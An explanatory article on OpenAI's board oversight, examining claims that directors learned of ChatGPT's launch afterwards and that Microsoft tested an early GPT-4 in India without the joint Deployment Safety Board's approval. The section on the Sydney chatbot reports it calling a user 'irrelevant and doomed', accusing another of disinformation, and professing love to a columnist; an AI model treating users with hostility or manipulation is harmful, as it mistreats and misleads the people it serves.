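# AI product launches that company boards learned about only afterwards

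## What is a board of directors supposed to know about a product launch?

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for a company or nonprofit. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the organisation from day to day, and can remove that person. Former directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, say they learned of important releases only afterwards. A release here means giving people outside the development team access to an AI system. The two best-documented cases are the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a disputed test in India of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner. The directors apparently discovered the ChatGPT launch through Twitter, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024).

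Whether anything went wrong in either case depends on what the directors should have been told, by whom and how early. In most companies, directors hear about most launches late or not at all, and nobody objects. OpenAI's board had an unusual duty and position, and both affect how far that practice applies to it.

### Directors and executives

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and employees who manage the organisation, but does not manage it itself. The board selects the chief executive, evaluates that person's work, and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, which is relevant when weighing his opinions about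 OpenAI itself, but his description of a board's role is close to the standard textbook account.

Executives are full-time employees who sit in the meetings where teams set launch dates and can see for themselves when a date moves. Outside directors do not work for the company and depend on others for news of it. Most have another job. They attend a limited number of meetings a year, read papers that management has prepared, and ask questions about what the papers contain. If the papers leave out a launch, the directors have little reason to ask about it.

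Boards still have good reasons to leave launches to management. A software company may change its products every week, far more often than any board can usefully meet. Executives know more about the product than directors do. And a board that voted for a launch is in a weaker position to blame the chief executive if it goes badly. So boards give management the power to decide on launches, which is called delegated authority, and keep a short list of matters for themselves. They may or may not require management to report back.

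Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, testified at the trial about some of the matters the board considered. According to Local News Matters, the directors considered a large energy supply deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had a financial interest. They decided whether Zilis could remain a director after she disclosed her family ties to Musk. In 2023 they voted on the contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. A new website for trying out a language model does not, at first sight, seem to belong with big contracts, conflicts of interest and board membership, which are typical board business.

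A weakness of delegation is that the board relies for information on the same people it supervises. In a video deposition shown to the jury, Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, said that OpenAI's structure needed the organisation's leadership to keep the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra's summary. She voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so she is hardly a neutral witness about him. But any board with outside directors depends on the organisation's leadership in this way, whoever the chief executive is.

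### Notice, consultation and approval

People who say a board was "left out" of a launch can mean different things. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has built an app that answers tenants' legal questions, and its chief executive wants to open it to the public on 1 June.

The chief executive gives notice by emailing the directors on 20 May to tell them what the app does and when it opens. Nobody has to reply, and the launch can go ahead without an answer. It is consultation if the email also asks what the directors think. If two of them write back that the app gives bad advice about evictions, the chief executive ought to take the objection seriously but may still go ahead. Approval is stronger. In that case Larkfield's rules require a vote, the launch goes on the agenda for 25 May, and the app stays closed without a majority. Later reporting means that the chief executive opens the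 app on 1 June and mentions it at the July meeting, with a slide of user numbers.

Advance notice gives a director time to act before a launch, even without a vote on it. Between 20 May and 1 June, a worried director can phone the chief executive, ask to see the test results, or persuade colleagues to call a meeting. In July the same director can ask for an inquiry or press for the app to be withdrawn, but thousands of tenants may already have acted on its advice.

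A board can also have the power to stop a launch without having to approve each one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in December 2023, allowing the directors to hold back a model that management has judged safe. At Larkfield, the equivalent rule would let the app open on 1 June unless the board stepped in, whereas an approval rule would keep it closed until the board agreed. The power to stop a launch is therefore of little use to directors who have not been told the date.

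A former director who says "we were not told" is alleging that the company failed to notify the board. That is a smaller claim than "they had no right to launch without us", which would need a rule requiring the board's approval. A chief executive can fully answer the larger claim by pointing out that no such rule existed, but that does not answer the complaint that the board was not told.

### OpenAI's board in late 2022

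OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors, and placed it under the control of the nonprofit's board. The for-profit's primary duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of its mission. OpenAI said at the time that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting that duty first, even at the cost of their financial stake. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who later opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, quote a similar provision in the operating agreement, which puts the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. As Fortune (2023) explained when the board dismissed Altman, the directors did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had invested billions but had no right to instruct them.

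A board that serves shareholders can reasonably use money as a first guide to what deserves its attention, and by that measure a free, experimental product with a small budget would rank low. OpenAI's directors had to ask whether a release was good for humanity, and its budget was little help in answering that. Schizer told the jury that the safety of AI is a core part of OpenAI's mission. On cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about the technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand it to judge what a nonprofit board is responsible for, and he seems right on this narrow point. The directors' duty to the mission is a strong argument for telling them about releases that raise safety questions. It is a weaker argument for making every release wait for their vote, because the duty does not make them managers.

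The legal structure also separated the directors somewhat from the work. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, OpenAI's nonprofit reported only two employees and revenue of $44,485. The people building and selling the products worked mostly for the related for-profit organisations. The return also listed nine voting directors at the end of the year, six of them independent, whose average weekly hours are shown here.

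| Director | On OpenAI's staff? | Position or background | Hours a week at the nonprofit | Hours a week at related organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive | 5 | 35 |
| Greg Brockman | Yes | Co-founder, chairman of the board | 5 | 35 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Co-founder, chief scientist | 5 | 35 |
| Adam D'Angelo | No | Technology entrepreneur | 3 | 0 |
| Reid Hoffman | No | Co-founder of LinkedIn | 3 | 0 |
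| Will Hurd | No | Former US congressman | 3 | 0 |
| Tasha McCauley | No | Technology entrepreneur | 3 | 3 |
| Helen Toner | No | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | 3 | 0 |
| Shivon Zilis | No | Worked for Musk's companies | 3 | 0 |

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which collects the nonprofit's filings, lists the same nine names for 2022. A tax return covers a whole year, so the list alone does not prove who was a director on a given day in November. But Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* records no changes to the board during 2022 and dates Hoffman's departure to January 2023, so it is safe to assume that all nine were directors when ChatGPT came out.

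Three of OpenAI's nine directors worked full time at the company, and one of those three ran it, so "the board did not know" about a launch cannot be true of every director. It can mean at most that the six outside directors did not know, or that nobody had told the board as a body, in a meeting or a message to all its members. Either would be a real failing if directors should have had notice, because what a chief executive knows does not help the other directors supervise that chief executive. But the phrase suggests that management kept the launch from every director, when some directors were part of management.

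The hours are self-reported averages and look rounded, but three hours a week is enough to read papers and prepare for meetings, and not enough to follow a product calendar. OpenAI had not picked all of these directors for experience in running products, though they were well placed to judge a safety question once somebody raised it with them. When Hurd joined in 2021, OpenAI said it chose him because it needed expertise in public policy. McCauley had run a company that made software for modelling cities and was an adjunct at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. Toner told the court that the largest part of her work at Georgetown is on catastrophic risks from AI.

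Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left OpenAI's board in the first half of 2023. The remaining outside directors at the time of Altman's dismissal were D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. McCauley and Toner later gave depositions for the trial. OpenAI began listing its directors on its website only in July 2023, according to a press report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

### Models and products

Accounts of these events often confuse models with products. A model is the trained system, while a product is what people use, and several products can run on one model. GPT-3.5 is the OpenAI language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, a product that lets anyone type a question on a website and get a written answer. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023; the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* described it that year as the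 company's most advanced. Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine, Bing, in early 2023.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft made Bing Chat, which ran partly on GPT-4, available to users before GPT-4 was officially released. A director who asked only about OpenAI's own launches would have missed that the public could already use an unannounced OpenAI model through another company's product.

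### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed AI models before they reached users. Its name has caused a good deal of confusion because it was not a board of directors. It did not appoint or dismiss anybody, and it had no legal responsibility for either company.

Microsoft described the panel in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023 in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. The two companies set up the panel's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment" (its use in further products). Teams from both companies then prepare papers for the panel on the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they did about them. These papers include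 the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. By the time of the document, the panel had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft describes the panel's task and procedure but doesn't name any of its members.

After the joint review, Microsoft alone reviews how the model behaves inside a particular product. For Bing Chat, Microsoft and OpenAI tested the underlying model, and a Microsoft team then tested the chatbot in several rounds before a limited preview. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, filtered some answers and widened access in steps. This is the company's own account, written for a government audience, and it describes the system as designed. Toner gave a less flattering account, testifying that the Deployment Safety Board's procedures became "less slapdash" during her time as a director but that she still worried about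 its "fragility", Local News Matters reported.

The thresholds leave some room for argument about which releases need a review. A new and more powerful model clearly does. A new product on an older model might not, and on some readings, a modified version of a model that has already passed might not either. A review by the Deployment Safety Board also doesn't mean the directors have been told. The panel could pass a release without any outside director hearing of it, and a director could know all about a release that the panel never reviewed.

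The two bodies are easy to confuse in press reports. Futurism calls the panel "an internal safety board", which leaves out Microsoft's part in it. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, calls it a "joint safety board", and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* calls it a "joint safety committee". Other bodies have had similar names. According to a list of trial exhibits on the site TechYes, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" to Musk in October 2015 as a "second key" for releases. In 2024, heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* used "Safety Board" for the Safety and Security Committee, which does consist of OpenAI directors. According to OpenAI's announcement that year, the company's leadership briefs this committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee can delay a release.

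In its trial coverage, Local News Matters wrote that after the release of "ChatGPT-4" Toner was concerned that "the board" had not known beforehand, and that she learned Microsoft had released a version without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. There is no product called ChatGPT-4. The name could refer to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, or GPT-4, released in March 2023. "The board" is the board of directors, while the Deployment Safety Board is the joint panel. The sentence therefore combines two separate complaints, one that OpenAI did not notify its directors and another that Microsoft did not get the panel's approval.

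## What did OpenAI's directors know before ChatGPT came out?

At least three of OpenAI's six outside directors apparently had no warning that ChatGPT was about to open to the public. Helen Toner and Shivon Zilis have said so themselves, and a press report's account of Tasha McCauley's testimony includes the same complaint. Sam Altman and two directors who joined the board after his dismissal have replied without saying that anyone told the board the launch was coming. They argue that the launch was too small a matter for directors because OpenAI was putting an older model on a free website and expected little from it.

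### The launch

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI had offered since March 2022 through its application programming interface (API). The API lets developers send text to a model from their own programs and receive its answers. By November OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 and was planning to release it gradually. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post, quotes at length an interview in which Altman gave most of this chronology. It also quotes Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, who gave the March date.

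In the statements that reporters have quoted, neither the former directors nor Altman say when OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT or how long the preparation took. If the decision came early, Altman could have mentioned it at a regular board meeting. Even if it came in the last few days, he probably had time to call or email the directors, because some employees seem to have known early enough to bet on the result. The Atlantic, in a passage that the forum post reproduces, reported that staff had started a pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. The story comes from one employee and reveals little about what Altman expected, but it suggests that the people closest to the launch did not expect a sensation.

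OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to The Atlantic, many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched. Another forum post, *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, describes ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" inside the company. OpenAI uses "research preview" for a public release that it presents as an experiment to gather feedback from users. The public, not just researchers, could try ChatGPT from the first day.

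The response was far larger than the guesses in the betting pool. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims against Elon Musk that ChatGPT attracted attention and users on an unprecedented scale. Altman told the jury in 2026 that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection", according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. OpenAI realised that it would need much more computing power for both research and the models the public was using. All this helps to explain why the directors' complaint later drew so much notice, but nobody at OpenAI knew any of it on 30 November.

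### The former directors' accounts

Toner made the complaint publicly on 28 May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the board "was not informed in advance" and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She gave the launch as one of several examples to support her claim that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), published in Fortune, reports that she also said Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

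On 6 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched a video of Toner's deposition, which is sworn testimony recorded before a trial. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that she said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, a Bloomberg story that the South China Morning Post ran in 2024, the directors saw an announcement on Twitter. The difference is small, but screenshots suggest that Toner may have learned of the product from people already trying it rather than from OpenAI's own publicity.

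She also testified that the news did not surprise her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had joined the board in late 2021, about a year before the launch. She said the board's lack of information led her to believe that Altman did not want to help it oversee the company.

Reports of Toner's testimony quote her differently. Robertson and colleagues at The Verge include the word "very" in "not very informed". *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) replaces "very" with an ellipsis, and Local News Matters omits it without marking the gap. "Not very informed" is a milder criticism than "not informed" because it allows that the directors heard about some things. It is also easier to reconcile with Altman's statement that he had discussed release plans with them. The reports also disagree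 about which launch she meant. Local News Matters links her concern to "ChatGPT-4", while The Verge and the Daily Journal link it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT is probably correct, since Toner also named it in 2024.

Zilis testified in person on the same day. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors, and that the "entire board" had "voiced extreme concern" about "that whole massive thing". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI. AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which reposts part of The Verge's coverage, adds that the matter came up at a board meeting. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she gave the launch as an example of why she had begun to worry about Altman's leadership.

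Zilis has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink, so she had reasons to help his case. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of the cross-examination on differences between Zilis's testimony in court and her earlier deposition. Local News Matters lists the main points on which Eddy challenged her, and the ChatGPT launch is not among them. That does not prove Zilis right, but OpenAI's lawyers had a clear opportunity to dispute her account with any email or minutes showing that the board knew beforehand.

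McCauley's account is the least detailed. She had been a director for four years when ChatGPT came out, and the jury saw parts of her deposition on 7 May 2026. According to a TechCrunch article, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Altman did not inform the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is not entirely clear how closely it follows her words. Piedmont Exedra covered the same deposition in some detail and did not mention ChatGPT. In the testimony that TechCrunch quotes directly, McCauley spoke more broadly, saying that the board's job was to oversee the for-profit company beneath it and that the directors had little confidence in the information they received for that purpose.

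| Speaker | What the person says about notice | What the person says happened next | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | The board had no advance word of ChatGPT | She saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised | How and when the other directors heard |
| Shivon Zilis | OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with the board | The board expressed extreme concern, and the matter came up at a meeting | The date of the meeting, and what Altman said there |
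| Tasha McCauley | Altman did not tell the board of the decision to launch publicly (reporter's paraphrase) | Nothing specific to ChatGPT | Whether she already knew that OpenAI was building a chatbot |
| Sam Altman | He had often discussed a release plan with the board | OpenAI did not expect the public's response | Whether the plan included ChatGPT |

The three women agree that the board got no advance notice. Their accounts differ more in tone than in fact. Toner describes a director who had stopped expecting to be told things and Zilis describes an alarmed board, which could both be true of the same few weeks.

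The Verge's fuller version of Zilis's remark suggests that the directors became alarmed only after the launch. She was talking about a "massive thing" that had happened, and hardly anyone had expected the launch to be massive. Directors who had heard nothing about a launch also could not have objected to it in advance. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) confuses the timing by introducing her remark as a glimpse of turmoil while OpenAI "prepared for" the release. A reader could conclude that the directors objected beforehand and that Altman went ahead anyway, which would be a much graver accusation.

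Zilis's phrase "entire board" cannot be literally right either, since Altman was himself a director and the extreme concern was about his silence. The reported testimony does not settle whether the other two staff directors, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, knew about ChatGPT beforehand. Zilis must have meant the outside directors, or most of them. For three of those, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Adam D'Angelo, the only evidence is her phrase and Toner's "we". It is reasonable to believe that they did not know either, but this is less certain than it is for the women who described it themselves.

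### OpenAI's reply

Altman answered soon after the podcast. He said OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as low-key and did not expect what followed. He also said that GPT-3.5 had been available for about eight months and that he had "of course" talked a lot with the board about a release plan the company was moving towards. In an interview on 29 May 2024, he said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events, but did not say which parts he thought were wrong.

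The next day, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after it dismissed Altman in November 2023, made a similar case in The Economist, replying to an article by Toner and McCauley. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes their description of ChatGPT as a research project, meant to help OpenAI learn how useful its models were in conversation. They pointed out that it was built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also said that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in the previous six months, but neither was a director in 2022, so they could not have seen what he told the board then.

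At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, named several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, and asked Altman whether he agreed. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. Lopatto and Field reported that he also said he felt badly about "misunderstandings" with the board. He did not say in either answer whether he had told the directors about ChatGPT.

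The defence is stronger than it sounds in these short answers. The main reason for a board like OpenAI's to care about a release is that a new model might let people do harm that no earlier system allowed. By November 2022 developers had been using GPT-3.5 for eight months, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could already have tried to reach it through the API, and OpenAI had had time to notice problems. Mayne went further and argued that ChatGPT was a "much more aligned" version of the model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it to behave more as it intended. In his view, the directors had missed the release of a safer version of a model already on the market, and he said he was confused about why anyone thought this was a big deal.

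The outside directors had only a few hours a week to deal with big contracts and conflicts of interest, and a web page with a chatbot on it looks minor by comparison. The post that calls ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" argues that a product with such modest prospects may have been too minor for a chief executive to need to report it to the board, and suggests looking at what else came up in board meetings.

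*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that Toner's claim is true, but says that Altman's silence would clearly be misconduct only if he had broken an expectation the board had set. No such expectation has become public. The evaluation also argues that much of the force of Toner's story comes from ChatGPT's later popularity, and that it is unfair to judge Altman by a success that everyone agrees was unexpected.

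### What was known in November 2022

The objection about hindsight is correct, so everything that happened after the launch has to be set aside. That includes Zilis's "massive thing", which describes the result, and the need for more computing power. This leaves a free public chatbot, a model that developers already knew, a modest forecast and a board responsible for a mission.

Altman's remark about the release plan matters most because it is the only part of his answer about what the directors heard, but it is unclear which release he meant. A moment later he says that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and was working out a gradual release plan "for that". If the plan he discussed with the board covered only GPT-4, the directors could have discussed it at length without learning that a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 would come first. If the plan included ChatGPT, the board had already spent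 time on the subject, and telling the directors the release date would have been an obvious step. Either way, his remark does not show that they had advance notice of ChatGPT's release.

Altman's account also weakens the argument that product launches were too minor to bring to this board. He said the directors discussed how OpenAI would release its models, as well as the contracts and conflicts of interest that Zilis remembered.

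The description of ChatGPT as a simple interface to an existing model is nearly right. Altman said that ChatGPT was "based on" GPT-3.5, and Taylor and Summers said much the same. Mayne called GPT-3.5 the base model and ChatGPT a safer version of it. So OpenAI had apparently changed the model as well as building a website for it. The change may well have been an improvement, but directors could only ask how OpenAI knew that if they had heard about the change. The audience was also different. The API was for developers who wrote their own programs, while ChatGPT was for anybody, including people who had never used a language model and didn't know how often one could be wrong. Whether a new interface counts as a new release is partly a matter of definition, but a change of audience on this scale is relevant to a mission to benefit humanity.

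The betting pool is strong evidence that Altman hadn't hidden a product he expected to be a hit from his directors, but it is weaker evidence that they had no need to know. A guess of 100,000 users in a week is modest for a consumer product, but that is a lot of people for an experiment. If Taylor and Summers are right, OpenAI released ChatGPT to find out how useful its models would be in conversation, so it didn't yet know how the release would turn out. The most Altman could fairly have told the board was that the effect would probably be small.

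Suppose he had done so in an email two days before the launch, which might have read: "On Wednesday we are putting a free chatbot on a public website. It uses a version of GPT-3.5, which developers have had since March. We're calling it a research preview and expect fewer than 100,000 users in the first week." Most of the directors would probably have done nothing after reading it. One of them might have asked what OpenAI had changed in the model, or whether the Deployment Safety Board, the joint review panel with Microsoft, had looked at it. None of the three women is reported as saying she would have tried to stop the launch. The email would have taken a few minutes to write, and the directors would have learned about the product from the company they oversaw.

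The defence is therefore persuasive against the claim that ChatGPT needed the board's approval, since nothing about the launch, as people saw it in November 2022, called for a vote. It is much less persuasive against Toner's complaint that the board wasn't told beforehand, because a launch too minor for a meeting agenda can still merit a short email.

Without a rule requiring Altman to tell the board about launches, his silence about a single one does not show bad faith. He may not have thought to mention it. But it would be odd if a chief executive had to keep the board informed only about subjects the board had listed in advance.

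Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, reaches a similar verdict. He thinks a company should tell its board about new products even when it calls them research previews, but he accepts that people cut corners and that nobody foresaw the reaction. Taken alone, he writes, the omission was a serious failure of process but not a very big deal. He gives it more weight as part of the longer pattern that Toner alleged. That seems fair, though it means the ChatGPT launch cannot prove the larger accusation by itself, and Toner did not claim that it could.

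The Atlantic reported that some safety staff also did not know about the launch beforehand, which makes it less likely that Altman singled out the directors. OpenAI seems to have told few people who were not working on the product. The board still had reason for concern, because directors who relied on safety staff to warn them about a release would have received no warning from staff who did not know about it.

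If Zilis's account of the board meeting is accurate, the argument about expectations applies to ChatGPT and to very little after it, because once directors had complained to Altman that OpenAI had released a product without telling them, he knew they wanted to hear about such releases, whether or not there was a written rule. The reports of her testimony do not mention minutes or give a date.

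## Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India before the safety review?

Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 in India before the safety review, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. The company was almost certainly testing a chatbot on Bing users in India in late 2022, months before it announced Bing Chat. According to a former OpenAI employee and a Wall Street Journal report, the test used an early version of GPT-4 that the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI-Microsoft review panel, had not approved. In June 2024 Microsoft denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. The least documented part is how OpenAI's outside directors heard about the test. In the most specific account, an employee told one of them after a board meeting.

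### A chatbot called Sydney

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes the exchange Gupta posted. The chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta talked of reporting the chatbot, it allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed." According to Semafor, a Microsoft representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

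Hardly anyone else noticed for three months. Microsoft announced the new Bing in early February 2023, and users soon reported hostile and bizarre replies. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a conversation in which the chatbot gave its name as Sydney and said it loved him. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping firm Nomic then came across Gupta's thread. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes how his discovery spread on Twitter and reached Gary Marcus, a researcher and well-known critic of the AI industry. Marcus first suspected a hoax but then decided the thread was real. Schmidt thought Microsoft had also used the chatbot in Indonesia.

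Neither Fortune, which published Mollman's article, nor Futurism could verify the transcripts, and chatbot conversations are easy to make up. But Gupta's thread used Microsoft's code name for the chatbot nearly three months before Roose's column made it famous, so the name is unlikely to have been a guess.

Microsoft also confirmed the testing itself. Its spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year with no one complaining", but later accepted that his team had missed some complaints. In 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, also spoke of tests in India and disputed only the claim that the model was GPT-4.

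### Which model was Bing using?

The users' complaints do little to identify the model. Gupta's chatbot sounded like the Bing Chat of February 2023, which ran partly on GPT-4, but Microsoft could have kept the name and many of the chatbot's instructions while changing the underlying model. Futurism describes another exchange from the thread, dated 5 December 2022, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk now owned the company. Musk had bought Twitter only weeks earlier, so any language model trained on older text could have made the same mistake.

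Microsoft had the opportunity to use GPT-4. Its Bing team later wrote that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with them the previous summer, and that seeing it had prompted them to explore how to build it into Bing. By November 2022, Microsoft had apparently had an early form of GPT-4 for several months. Testing it on a chatbot already running in India would have been a natural step, but that does not show that Microsoft did so.

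Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, made the allegation publicly in June 2024. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. According to the article, "some OpenAI employees believed" that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the panel's approval. His account is second-hand on both the model and the approval, and he is not reported to have seen the test or any of the panel's papers.

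Kokotajlo does not seem to have had a financial reason to invent the story. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. But he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, and in 2025 he was one of 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, as Fortune (2025) reported. Someone that worried might be quick to believe a rumour about a skipped safety review. Rosie Campbell, another former safety employee who signed the brief, told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her testimony fits Kokotajlo's general picture of the company but is not evidence of which model Bing was using.

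Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out in June 2024 that the India story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article, and that Microsoft denied it. The public evidence was thin at the time.

Shaw categorically denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Microsoft ran the tests, so it is in a good position to know which model it used. But this was a press statement about events some 18 months earlier, and Parakhin's mistake about the complaints shows that Microsoft's executives could be wrong about what had happened in the company's own trials. Shaw's denial also went much further than Microsoft's earlier statements.

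| Date | Speaker for Microsoft | What the speaker said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Caitlin Roulston | Sydney was based on "earlier models", and testing in India began in late 2020 | Which model Microsoft was using by late 2022 |
| February 2023 | Unnamed spokesperson, to Futurism | Testing of a feature based on earlier models began "more than a year ago" | Where the tests took place and what the models were |
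| February 2023 | Mikhail Parakhin | Sydney ran in several markets for a year | Whether Microsoft changed the model during that year |
| June 2024 | Frank Shaw | The Indian tests used no OpenAI model | Whose model they did use |

Roulston's statement covers only when the testing began and what Sydney was based on, so it does not rule out GPT-4, though it can read like a denial. GPT-4 did not exist in late 2020, but Microsoft could have started with an older model and tried GPT-4 in the same chatbot two years later. Most of her sentence would still have been accurate. Shaw's statement does not leave that possibility open, so he and Kokotajlo's colleagues cannot both have been right.

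In 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint panel's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises her report. She published it after Shaw's denial, so she presumably thought her sources were good enough to contradict him. If those sources were the same OpenAI employees whose beliefs Kokotajlo had passed on, her report adds less evidence than it seems to. But it includes details about OpenAI's board that Kokotajlo did not give, which suggests she had at least one other source.

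Helen Toner testified under oath about a Microsoft release that did not have the panel's approval. Her testimony also seems to support the allegation, but Local News Matters reported it unclearly, so it is hard to be certain that she meant the Indian test. The jury did not have to resolve the matter, because it ruled against Musk in May 2026 for suing too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #73*.

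It is more likely than not that at least part of the Indian test used an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI's employees had some chance of recognising their own company's model, and a major newspaper repeated the claim after Microsoft had rejected it. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article has no correction, but the Times may have revised the story online after the Herald reprinted it. The main evidence against the claim is Shaw's statement from June 2024, which may no longer reflect Microsoft's position.

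### Had the Deployment Safety Board cleared it?

Neither side has argued that the panel approved a GPT-4 test in India. Shaw said that no OpenAI model was involved, in which case the panel would have had none to review. He also said that a review took place before Microsoft released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, but that release came later. If he was wrong about the model used in India, nothing else in his statement suggests that anyone reviewed the test beforehand. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on which model Bing was using, and a missing approval is about as likely as the use of GPT-4.

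Sydney's users included members of the public who took their complaints to an ordinary support forum, and Microsoft had been running it in several countries. Microsoft would therefore have difficulty arguing that this was a small trial that didn't need a review because it was part of developing a product rather than a release.

In his account of the early 2023 review, Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the release. It is unclear what this predecessor was, because Microsoft told the British government that the Deployment Safety Board's processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the companies agreed on a procedure first and gave the panel its name or its members later. If so, Microsoft might have lacked "the Deployment Safety Board's approval" in 2022 only because no body of that name existed. Kokotajlo's complaint would still have substance if there was a joint review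 at the time and Microsoft went ahead without it.

Kokotajlo said that the panel learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. This is hard to fit with the dates, because Schmidt drew attention to the Indian complaints only around 20 February 2023, after Microsoft had announced the product. The panel may have received earlier reports that never became public. Or Kokotajlo may have meant the weeks after the announcement, when Bing Chat was still open to a limited number of people, in which case the panel would have discovered the Indian tests at about the same time as everybody else. Parakhin admitted that his team had missed complaints, which makes it less likely that Microsoft had passed them on before then.

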